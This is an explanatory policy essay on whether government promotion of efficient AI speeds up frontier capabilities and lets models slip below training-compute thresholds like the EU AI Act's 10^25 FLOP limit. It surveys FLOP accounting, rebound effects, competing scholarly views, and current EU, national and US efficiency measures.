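# Does Policy for Efficient AI Speed Up AI Capabilities and Weaken Compute-Based Rules?

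## Training compute, efficiency and compute-based rules

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Many governments promote AI that uses less energy and computation. Some also use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight, by setting a legal threshold above which developers take on extra duties. These thresholds are a form of compute-based governance, which regulates AI through the chips and computation it needs. Other forms include monitoring data centres and controlling chip exports.

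Policies that promote efficient AI and rules based on training compute may work against each other. If training takes less computation, developers might build powerful models sooner, and some of those models might fall below the legal compute threshold. Either effect could occur without the other. Progress at the frontier, the highest capability any model has reached at the time, could speed up while the leading developers used more computation than ever and stayed well above the threshold. The rules could also become less effective without faster frontier progress if smaller developers learned to copy last year's best models with a fraction of the computation.

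In AI, "efficiency" refers to several different quantities, most of which do not affect the training compute that the laws count.

### What happens in a training run

Today's general-purpose models, which answer questions and write software, are neural networks. A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. During training, the model works through examples, and when it makes a mistake an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. A language model learns mostly by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The computer makes a forward pass through the network to get a prediction and a backward pass to work out the adjustment, and repeats this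 over trillions of tokens.

That long first phase is called pre-training. In post-training, developers then train the model on narrower material, such as expert answers or problems with checkable solutions. Once the model is in service, answering each request takes more computation. This is called inference, and it is not part of training compute.

### Counting FLOP

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers stored with a decimal point. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, often shortened to FLOPS, which readers can mistake for the plural of FLOP. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI calculate that an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, would perform about 1.9 × 10^20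 FLOP in a week. At that pace, a single A100 would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, so developers run thousands of chips at once. According to Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, the largest known training run was for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Developers can estimate the count in two ways, which the European Commission (2025) sets out in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models. One works from the hardware:

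C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that speed that the chips achieve. The other works from the model itself. For many large language models,

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is there because a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and a backward pass about four. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

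Deciding which compute to count is harder than adding it up. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including post-training and the generation of private synthetic data, even samples the developer discarded. It excludes tests of the model, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one (distillation). Every operation counts equally, whatever the precision of its numbers. Developers often use lower-precision numbers to save time and energy, which makes a run cheaper without lowering its FLOP count. The Commission asks for accuracy only to within 30%.

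### What a run costs

The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) divided development costs into AI chips, other server components, networking between servers, research staff and energy. For the models they studied, which date from 2023 and earlier, chips and staff were the largest costs and energy made up a few per cent. They counted only the value the hardware lost during each training run, because the chips are used for other work afterwards. They estimated that the hardware for OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, while the final training run cost about $40 million in lost hardware value and electricity.

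Their formula for the energy bill multiplies the price of electricity, the chip's rated power, the average share of that rating the chip draws, the number of chip-hours, and the data centre's power usage effectiveness, or PUE. PUE is the total power a data centre draws divided by the power its computers draw. At a PUE of 1.5, cooling and power distribution use half a kilowatt-hour for every kilowatt-hour that reaches the computers.

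### Facility, hardware and algorithmic efficiency

Facility efficiency is how little power a data centre uses beyond its computers, measured by power usage effectiveness (PUE). Hardware efficiency is the number of operations a chip performs per joule or per dollar of its price. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability.

A hypothetical training run shows how their effects differ. A developer trains a model on 5,000 chips for ten weeks, or about 6 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and achieves half of it. The hardware formula gives 5,000 × 6,000,000 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the run takes 8.33 million chip-hours. If each chip, with its share of the server, draws one kilowatt, the computers use 8.33 gigawatt-hours (GWh), and at a PUE of 1.5 the whole data centre uses 12.5 GWh. If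 electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and hardware costs $1.80 per chip-hour, the developer pays $15 million for hardware and $1 million for electricity, excluding staff.

| Change to the run | Training compute | Electricity | Hardware and electricity bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 12.5 GWh | $16.0 million |
| Better cooling cuts PUE from 1.5 to 1.2 | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 10 GWh | $15.8 million |
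| New chips work twice as fast at the same power and price | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.25 GWh | $8.0 million |
| A better algorithm reaches the same capability with half the compute | 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.25 GWh | $8.0 million |

The new chips and the better algorithm each halve the developer's bill, but only the algorithm reduces the FLOP a regulator counts. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the algorithm takes the model from above the limit to below it with no loss of capability. The chips and the cooling leave the FLOP count unchanged. The cooling saves a fifth of the electricity and about 1% of the money.

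The AI Act tells the Commission to revise the Act's compute threshold in the light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler suspect that the mention of hardware reflects a misunderstanding. A given number of operations produces the same model on cheaper chips, but cheaper chips let more developers afford a run of a given size, so smaller firms may end up above the threshold.

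The term "algorithmic efficiency" is slightly misleading, because better training data also lowers the compute a model needs. Epoch AI, in its *Gradient Updates* newsletter, calls the combined gains software progress and suggests that data may account for most of them. For example, DistilBERT, an early small language model distilled from a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. The overall rate of progress is disputed, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times less compute each year for the same capability.

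### Effective compute

The developer in the example might not pocket the saving from the better algorithm. It could spend the full 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP again and get a more capable model than before with an identical FLOP count. Researchers express the difference as effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date

Here the gain is 2, so the effective compute is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount the developer would have needed to match the new model with the old algorithm. For the smaller run in the last row of the table, the same formula gives 7.5 × 10^24 × 2 = 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This equals the figure for the original run, as it should, because the two models are equally capable.

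An efficiency gain can be given as a single figure only if the improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Epoch AI warns that some improvements save proportionally more in larger runs, so no single figure describes their gain. The figure also depends on which capability test the researcher picks. Heim and Koessler considered effective compute useful inside companies but advised against using it in regulation, because researchers disagree about which test to use and when to apply it, and outsiders lack the access needed to calculate it.

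### Why regulators count compute

Regulators wanted a trigger that works before anyone knows how risky a particular model is. Training compute appealed to them mainly because it has correlated with capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a language model and its prediction error, and models with lower error have tended to do better at practical tasks.

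Training compute also has practical advantages over testing what a model can do. Testing has to wait until training is under way or complete, and testers disagree about method. A developer planning an expensive run knows roughly how many operations it will take, and knows the total well before release. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a worldwide mechanism for halting dangerous training, adds that tests of dangerous capabilities cannot catch kinds of failure that nobody has thought to look for. Outsiders can also check compute, since a cloud company can see how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or code. And because large runs are expensive, a high limit does not affect universities and small firms.

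Heim and Koessler also argue that compute-based rules are hard to game, because a developer that uses less compute with the same training method gets a weaker model. They treat better algorithms as ordinary technical progress, not evasion. That is a fair description of developers' motives, but a model trained with less compute can fall below the threshold whatever the motive.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law presumes that a model or its developer needs extra oversight. The developer estimates the FLOP used to train the model and, if the estimate passes the threshold, notifies the regulator and takes on additional duties. In the AI Act, these include testing the model, reducing serious risks, reporting incidents and securing the model against theft. A developer may argue under the Act that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold,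 and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold that it judges to be equally capable or influential. Heim and Koessler describe a good threshold as an initial filter for finding the few models worth examining, with their safeguards decided after that examination.

Training compute is a crude filter for risk because it predicts error, error predicts capability and capability predicts risk, each only loosely. The link between compute and capability has loosened further in recent years. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons step by step before answering, used about 20%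 of its training compute for post-training. For Meta's earlier Llama 3 model, it estimates that an important part of post-training used about 1% as much compute as pre-training. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training compute, partly because the rest was so small. The growth of post-training has weakened the case for that advice, and the EU's broader count looks like the better choice, though it still omits the compute that a released model uses to answer questions. Erben and colleagues nonetheless judged training compute the best available proxy for capability before a model's release.

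### What becomes of the savings

A developer that can train the same model with half the compute may not halve its compute use. The rebound effect is the part of an expected saving that is lost because lower cost leads to more use. In the example, the better algorithm should save 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer instead trains a bigger model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, it saves only 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the rebound is 60%. If the bigger model takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the rebound is 167%, and the developer uses more compute than before the improvement.

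A rebound above 100% is called a Jevons paradox, after the English economist William Stanley Jevons. In *The Coal Question* (1865), he argued that more efficient steam engines would not save Britain's coal, because cheaper steam power spread to more uses and total coal consumption rose. Erben and colleagues write that the AI industry has tended to reinvest efficiency gains in larger models and has not reduced its overall spending on compute, which would imply a rebound of at least 100%.

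Rebound describes the use of a resource. For the effect on capability, Heim and his colleague Konstantin Pilz use two other terms. The performance effect is that greater efficiency lets a developer reach higher capability with the same compute, and the access effect is that it lets more developers reach a given capability. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* gives the example of training a program to classify pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, with 93% accuracy. This cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By then almost anybody could afford that level of accuracy, and a laboratory that still had $1,000 to spend could aim for higher accuracy.

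Heim and Pilz measure compute in dollars invested, so in their account cheaper chips produce both effects, just as better algorithms do. Cheaper chips can therefore let many more developers reach a capability without changing the FLOP each of them needs or which side of a threshold they fall on.

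## Three views of what efficiency policy does to AI progress

There are three main views of what happens when a government promotes efficient AI. The first is that the policy speeds up AI and weakens the limits on it. The second is that it saves energy, opens up research and has little effect on frontier AI. The third is that efficiency gains will happen whatever governments do, so the focus should be on adapting the rules. Few authors have written about the whole question. Specialists in compute governance seldom discuss environmental policy, and researchers on AI's energy use seldom discuss compute thresholds. Each view therefore combines premises from several authors, who might not accept the rest of it.

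### Efficiency policy speeds up AI and weakens the limits on it

The argument has four links:

1. Policy makes AI more efficient than the market alone would have made it.
2. Developers spend the savings on more training, so capabilities advance faster.
3. As algorithms improve, a given capability needs less training compute.
4. Thresholds therefore stop catching dangerous models.

No published paper appears to make this whole argument about efficiency policy. Its premises about falling compute needs and failing thresholds come from writers on compute governance. Its premises about neglected savings and increased spending come mostly from environmental researchers, who were concerned with other problems.

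The fullest account of how compute thresholds fail is in *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. He considers a regime far stricter than the AI Act, in which states would ban training runs above a compute threshold, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and check one another's compliance. Such a regime works only while advanced models need clusters large enough for inspectors to find and any model trained below the threshold is harmless.

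Better algorithms undermine both conditions. If a dangerous model needs less compute than the threshold allows, governments have to lower the threshold. If it needs few enough chips, somebody can train it on hardware that nobody monitors. In the extreme case, a single consumer graphics processor would be enough to train the model, and Barnett thinks compute-based governance would then probably be infeasible.

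Barnett builds on a proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would leave unmonitored only clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train. As a rough calculation, suppose the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues use. In just under six years, a model as capable as one that takes 10,000 chips today could then be trained on 16 of the same chips, in a run of the same length.

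Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another such invention could give regulators little warning. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that algorithm research is largely intellectual work, which AI systems may automate early. If they do, inspectors would need to monitor more and more computing power to detect the same capability.

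Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments without the option to restrain AI development and grades them by how hard they would be to undo. He rates the influence of AI companies "reversible", the loss of track of existing chips "difficult" to reverse, and continued algorithmic progress "almost impossible". This grading is plausible because a government can confiscate chips but cannot make researchers forget a method. Both Barnett and Scher et al. support restricting research that would weaken the threshold, reasoning that if governments limit only compute, capabilities will keep improving through algorithms.

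Barnett does not mention efficiency policy in this argument. For today, he recommends steps such as tracking chips and starting talks with China, but not slowing research into efficient training. Still, his reasoning leads fairly directly to an objection that a government funding ways to train with less compute is paying for progress that it may later want to forbid and cannot take back. The objection is strongest against a regime like his, where missing one model could be catastrophic. It is weaker against the AI Act, because a model below the Act's threshold escapes only some duties and the Commission can still designate it.

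*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), another MIRI paper, points out that researchers need compute to test new algorithms. A limit on compute may therefore slow the algorithmic progress that would otherwise make the limit ineffective.

The best-known support for the premise that the market leaves savings unclaimed comes from *Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019). *Green AI* sampled 60 papers from three leading AI conferences and recorded the main contribution each paper claimed. Between 75% and 90% of the papers at each conference aimed at greater accuracy, while at two of the conferences only 10% and 20% claimed a gain in efficiency. This is thin evidence about frontier companies today. The papers are at least seven years old and were written to compete for places at conferences, and a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars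 on a system has a much stronger reason to economise.

The argument's two claims are also in tension. A developer that finds a better algorithm can reinvest the saving in a more capable model and stay above the threshold, where the regulator can see it, or keep the money and drop below the threshold with a model no better than its last. Because it cannot do both with the same saving, efficiency policy can speed up frontier progress and weaken thresholds at the same time only if developers respond differently, with the richest reinvesting while others match last year's capability at lower cost.

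### Efficiency policy is worth having and barely touches the frontier

The case for efficiency as a goal in its own right also goes back to Schwartz and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Allen Institute for AI. They called research that gets better results by using massive computing power "Red AI", and research that produces new results without increasing computation, and ideally while reducing it, "Green AI". *Green AI* (2025), a systematic review with the same main title as their paper, finds that most authors still start from their definition, though later definitions put more weight on energy use across a system's whole life.

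They were reacting to an estimated 300,000-fold rise between 2012 and 2018 in the compute behind leading models. They made two complaints about it: the carbon footprint, and the cost, which shut out students and researchers without rich backers, particularly in emerging economies. They summed up the cost of a result in a simple relation:

Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

Here R is the result, E is the computation needed to process one example, D is the size of the training dataset and H is the number of experiments, such as trial runs with different settings. The three factors multiply, so halving each cuts the total computation to an eighth. Because accuracy rises slowly as each factor grows, Schwartz and colleagues expected researchers to find large savings in computation with little loss of accuracy.

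"Green AI" proposed that conferences reward efficiency as well as accuracy, and that researchers publish a "price tag" for developing, training and running a model. It chose floating-point operations as the unit, which regulators later adopted too. A count of operations allows a fair comparison between models, whereas carbon emissions depend on the local electricity supply, and electricity use and running time depend on the hardware.

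Research that lowers E or D lowers the FLOP count a regulator sees, so the original Green AI programme encourages the kind of efficiency that can bring a capable model below a threshold. Lowering H saves energy and money but has much less effect on the legal count, because the Commission leaves out failed experiments. Publishing the price tag would also help regulators, who could compare it with the developer's notification.

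Governments have since taken up parts of this programme. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, directs the Commission to request technical standards that include the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. The argument that such measures have little effect on the frontier rests on developers' incentives. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, observe that large developers can afford big teams and top researchers, and so often find better algorithms first. Their profits depend on these advances, so they increasingly keep them secret. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.

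Energy makes up only a few per cent of development costs, so developers have a much stronger reason to save compute than to save power. A rule about cooling or energy reporting can therefore change what developers do without making a training run much cheaper. This is the most persuasive part of the relaxed view, but it applies only to policies about electricity.

This view is harder to defend for publicly funded work on algorithms. If researchers neglect efficiency, as Schwartz and colleagues complained, then policy can add something that the market would not. If they do not neglect it, policy would do little for the environment either. University researchers may neglect efficiency while frontier companies pursue it, but the companies can read what the universities publish. The claim that policy barely affects the frontier therefore also depends on the leading companies having already found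 most of what the universities would discover.

The disagreement is also about values. Schwartz and colleagues wanted any "inspired undergraduate with a laptop" to be able to write a good research paper, so they welcomed wider access. Barnett fears wider access because it could let someone train a dangerous model on a consumer graphics processor. They had very different models in mind, and a policy could try to help small research projects without helping anybody copy frontier models. But a general improvement in algorithms would probably help both.

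Some environmental researchers doubt that efficiency will save energy. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, warn that Jevons paradox may apply to AI. Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, expect it to, although computing seemed to avoid it in the 2010s. Efficiency kept pace with demand then because demand for each service eventually levelled off. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps, keep improving as developers give them more computation, so demand has no natural ceiling. They expect developers to reinvest the gains even if hardware becomes 10 times more efficient and software 1,000 times. They also see little left to save on cooling, since the largest data centres already reach a PUE (total energy use divided by computing equipment's energy use) of about 1.1.

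These critics also assume that developers put the savings from efficiency back into AI, but they are concerned with emissions, so their remedies differ. Wiesner and colleagues propose caps on energy or compute, or taxes high enough to discourage wasteful uses. An energy cap would limit emissions no matter how efficient algorithms became, but it would not limit capability, because a developer under a fixed cap could still train a better model each year.

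### Efficiency gains will come anyway, so the rules must adapt

Pilz and colleagues treat falling costs as a trend that governments must plan around. Their model of access and performance effects implies that the largest investors usually reach a new capability first, and that others reach it later as costs fall. Overseeing a few large developers can therefore address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Heim and Pilz describe the interval before a capability spreads as a critical period. They argue that governments should use it to learn from the leading developers what is coming and to prepare defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. In some cases, governments might buy more time by limiting irresponsible groups' access to compute.

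Pilz and colleagues think that if a capability proved too dangerous for anyone to develop, a pause among the leaders would work only while few others could reach that capability. They doubt that any measures could fully control its spread after that. Barnett's view is similar and differs mainly in emphasis, since he wants to preserve the option of stopping and they put more weight on living with capabilities that spread.

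Heim and Koessler advise regulators to use compute thresholds as a first filter and to revise them. They acknowledge that better algorithms create a dilemma. Lowering the threshold as algorithms improve keeps the rules at the same level of capability but extends them to start-ups and universities that can hardly afford to comply, while raising it spares small developers but accepts more risk. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that any fixed threshold will capture more models every year, so the caseload may grow even if the law does not change.

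Heim and Koessler do not think the threshold must fall as fast as compute needs do. Better defences or a better-prepared society could make a given capability less dangerous, so regulators need to lower the threshold no faster than algorithms improve. They also expect the link between compute and risk to loosen gradually, which is harder to reconcile with the 7.2-fold jump attributed to the transformer. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which also supports compute governance, recommends controls limited to specialised AI chips and concedes that risky capabilities will increasingly be achievable on hardware the controls do not cover.

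None of these authors assesses green policy, but their view implies that its effect is small compared with the underlying trend. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year without any policy, and a public programme then produces a one-off saving of 20%. Models with that capability would fall below a regulatory threshold about eleven weeks sooner. A programme that permanently raised the rate from 3 to 3.5 times a year would have a larger effect because the gains compound, but it would shorten the time needed for a tenfold fall only from 25 months to 22. On these assumptions, a regulator unprepared for the programme's effect would also have been unprepared for the underlying trend.

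### Hooker's objection to thresholds as such

Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts that fixed thresholds were a good idea in the first place. She was then head of Cohere For AI, the research lab of the language-model company Cohere. She criticized the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations and the 10^26 threshold in a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, and found no published justification for either number.

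Part of Hooker's case is that better data, fine-tuning, distillation and new network designs all raise capability without a matching rise in training compute. On one public leaderboard, the best scores of models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She expects that as small models improve, some risky ones will fall below the threshold and escape audits.

Her comparisons mostly concern model size. For example, Aya 23 8B beats the older BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% of its parameters. But a model that size would use about as much training compute as BLOOM if it were trained on 22 times as many tokens. The comparisons show that parameter counts are a poor guide to capability, but they are weaker evidence about FLOP.

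Other parts of the case against compute thresholds don't depend on algorithmic progress. Scaling laws are much less reliable for predicting when a particular dangerous skill will appear than for predicting a model's error rate on its training objective. Thresholds treat two models with equal FLOP counts the same even if only one has had safety training. The US order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, which a developer could avoid by keeping such data below half of the total. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds that a model below a threshold may match one above it if its operator uses more computation on each answer.

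Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically each year and combines several measures, and Cohere For AI's *The Limits of Thresholds* proposes the same to policymakers. Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges the purpose of thresholds, because in their scheme exceeding one only triggers closer scrutiny. That is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, but not to the complaint that they miss dangerous ones, because models below the threshold don't get that scrutiny. Catching those models depends on how quickly regulators revise the threshold or find them by other means.

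### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to a handful of questions, most of them open to evidence:

- How much training compute or cost do efficiency policies save that developers would not have saved anyway? The worried view needs a substantial amount. If the policies mainly cut electricity use, it loses its starting point.
- What do developers do with a saving? If they spend it on more training, the frontier moves faster and the leaders stay above the thresholds. If they keep it, policy saves energy and more models drop out of sight.
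- How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling, and how smoothly? A gradual decline gives regulators time to revise a number. A sudden drop might not.
- Who gains most? Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to stay ahead, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that new algorithms help large training runs more than small ones. If followers gain more, dangerous capabilities spread sooner and the case for watching only the leaders weakens.
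- Can a threshold keep up? The answer depends on what it is for. A threshold that triggers reporting can miss a few models and still be useful, while one that enforces a ban may not survive a single miss.

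## What efficiency policies require, and how much of the cost of training they reach

Efficiency policy can speed up frontier AI only if it saves developers something they would not have saved anyway. Most measures now in force apply to data-centre buildings, and these cannot change how many operations a training run takes. A few measures cover AI models themselves, but so far they require only paperwork, and more demanding ones exist only as requests or studies. Governments also fund research into more efficient chips and methods, but they spend little compared with AI companies.

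### Rules for data centres

The European Union has introduced its rules in stages. *Data centres and energy consumption*, a survey of these rules by the law firm White & Case, describes the 2023 revision of the Energy Efficiency Directive, which requires operators to report the energy performance of any data centre whose computers can draw 500 kilowatts or more. A one-gigawatt site, the size that the largest AI companies now build, draws 2,000 times as much, so the duty covers every European site capable of training a large model. Under this duty, operators only have to measure and disclose figures such as their energy use, water use and reused heat.

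On 21 September 2026 the Commission put forward a common rating scheme based on those reports. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), a draft from March, sorted data centres into seven classes by PUE, from A for 1.15 or less to G for more than 1.9, and graded water use similarly. The Commission writes the scheme as a delegated regulation, which the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block during a two-month scrutiny period. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reported that the Commission expected the first labels in 2027 and a review by the end of 2028.

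A label does not oblige the owner of a class G data centre to improve it, and it covers only part of the electricity problem. Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticised the March draft for ignoring the efficiency of the computers inside the building. PUE does not measure this. If an operator replaces its servers with new ones that do the same work on half the power, the PUE may even get worse, because some of the cooling and lighting load stays the same while the computing load shrinks.

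The EU may later set binding minimum performance standards for data centres. According to the European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), a consultation on the standards closes on 14 December 2026, and the Commission plans a legislative proposal for the second quarter of 2027. The supporting study runs for 24 months from early 2026, so the proposal is due before the study ends. Parliament and the member states would then have to negotiate the text, so a binding EU limit is unlikely before 2028.

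Some governments already limit the PUE of data centres. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act covers data centres of 300 kilowatts or more. According to White & Case's *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act* (2025), new sites had to meet a PUE limit from 1 July 2026 and older ones from 1 July 2027. The limit for new sites, as enacted in 2023, was 1.2. China's 2024 action plan for green data centres set comparable figures for the end of 2025. The national average was to fall below 1.5, new large data centres were to reach 1.25 or better, and projects in the designated national computing hubs were to stay within 1.2.

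The EU's largest proposal for data centres, the Cloud and AI Development Act, is mainly about building more of them. The European Parliament's official summary of the proposal, *Cloud and AI Development Act*, gives the aim as tripling EU capacity in five to seven years. The Commission proposed the act on 3 June 2026, and it was still in progress when the Parliament updated its briefing, *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), on 18 November. The law firm Arthur Cox expects adoption no earlier than 2027 or 2028.

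Under the proposal, efficiency can help a site qualify for benefits. A site designated as a "strategic project" would get its permits within 18 months, or within 12 if it were in one of the acceleration zones that member states would have to create. To be designated, a project would have to meet at least two criteria from a list that includes having highly sustainable or innovative features, using European chips, helping to stabilise the grid and relieving a major shortage of computing power. According to Jones Day's *EU Data Center Rules Combine Expansion Incentives with New Energy Obligations*, sites with a smaller energy footprint could also get priority grid connections and lower network fees.

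The EU's plan to triple capacity in five to seven years means growth of 17% to 25% a year. Bringing a wasteful building up to the best current standard would increase its computing power by about the same percentage, but only once. If the Act speeds up AI, it will do so mainly through construction, so a critic worried about faster AI has more reason to object to the permits than to the sustainability conditions attached to them.

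### Rules for AI models

The EU's AI Act contains a documentation duty, a request for technical standards and an invitation to write voluntary codes. The documentation duty already applies, but providers that released a model before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under Annex XI, providers of general-purpose models must record how much energy the model consumed. They may estimate the figure from the computation used if they do not know it. The record goes into technical documentation that the AI Office can request, so customers and rival developers do not automatically learn the figure.

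*Article 40* of the EU AI Act is the provision closest to an efficiency requirement. It instructs the Commission to request standards on energy-efficient development, along with work on reducing the energy that high-risk AI systems consume. A standard on development could in principle call for smaller models, better data or less computation, but none exists yet. The Bundesnetzagentur, the regulator responsible for much of the Act's enforcement in Germany, reports in *Energy and resource efficiency* that the standards bodies have not delivered the documents, so the detailed requirements remain undefined. The Act asks the Commission to report on progress by August 2028, when it could also recommend binding measures.

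The Commission is also studying an energy label for AI models. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes a consultation for a study that the Commission ordered on how to measure energy use across training and operation, and on the design of a possible energy and emissions label. MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reports that the Commission lacks a legal basis for such a label under the AI Act, so a mandatory label would probably need new legislation.

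The Commission does not seem to be in a hurry. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised an internal note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, and energy reporting and criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside. LexisNexis was unsure whether setting the criteria aside ruled out adopting them in 2026.

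### A conflict inside the AI Act

The AI Act encourages developers to use less energy and gives them more duties when they use more computation. White & Case points out that energy consumption can also contribute to a model's classification as a systemic risk, so providers have another reason to keep it low. This incentive is limited because Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating a model, mentions training energy only as one possible indicator of how much computation the training took, alongside cost and duration. If a provider knows its FLOP count, installing better cooling does not help it in the classification.

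Saving operations is different. If a future standard on energy-efficient development led a company to a training method that needs fewer operations, a run planned just above the Act's threshold could fall below it and still produce an equally capable model. The company would have done what Article 40 is meant to encourage, and the legal presumption of systemic risk would no longer apply. The Commission could still designate the model on other grounds, but it has reportedly set aside the criteria for doing so.

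The reward matters only to developers near the threshold. The largest known training run used about fifty times the threshold, and no plausible efficiency standard would bring a run of that size below it. A developer that large will have the same duties whatever it does, and has strong reason to spend its savings on a better model. So the conflict affects which mid-sized developers the rules cover, but hardly affects how fast frontier AI advances.

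### Research money and procurement

Public research programmes are the part of efficiency policy most likely to reduce training compute, because some of them fund research into methods that need less of it. One is SustainML, a European consortium that includes IBM, the French institute Inria and the University of Copenhagen. SustainML develops resource-aware optimisation methods and libraries of machine-learning models tuned for low energy use, according to the Bundesnetzagentur. Germany's environment ministry also funds a Green-AI Hub for small and medium-sized firms.

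France has made "frugal AI" a national theme. In June 2024 its standards body, AFNOR, published a voluntary general framework for frugal AI, under which developers first show that a task needs AI at all. The country's €73 million AI research programme also covers frugality. Testing whether a task needs AI would reduce the number of models but wouldn't make any model cheaper to train, so it wouldn't help a frontier developer. Research into frugal training methods might help one train models more cheaply.

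American programmes have concentrated on hardware. In 2023 the Department of Energy's agency for advanced energy research awarded $40 million to 15 projects on data-centre cooling through its COOLERCHIPS programme. The department also leads the EES2 pledge, under which companies and laboratories aim to double the energy efficiency of computer chips every two years for two decades. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the current improvement in AI hardware efficiency at roughly 40% a year, or almost a doubling every two years. Meeting the pledge would therefore require the industry to maintain its current pace, although doing so for twenty years would be an achievement.

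India's officials also speak of frugal AI, but the IndiaAI Mission mainly widens access to computing. The cabinet approved it in 2024 with a budget of about ₹10,370 crore (roughly $1.2 billion). It subsidises the hire of AI chips for start-ups and researchers and supports domestic language models. The subsidy lowers what users pay for chips but does not change the number of FLOPs needed to train a given model.

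Public purchasing has done little so far. The EU's criteria for buying greener data-centre services are only guidelines. Its binding ecodesign rules set minimum efficiency and maximum idle consumption for servers. Training keeps chips busy for weeks, so a limit on idle power has little effect on it. Under the Cloud and AI Development Act, public bodies buying cloud and AI services would have to weigh a new criterion besides price, but it rewards contributions to a European supply chain, not efficiency.

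### Energy's share of the bill

Whether these policies make frontier training cheaper depends first on how much of its cost is energy. Cottier and colleagues report that energy made up 2% to 6% of the full cost of developing GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, including experiments and staff. For the final training run alone, counting only hardware and energy, energy averaged 9% of the cost across frontier models.

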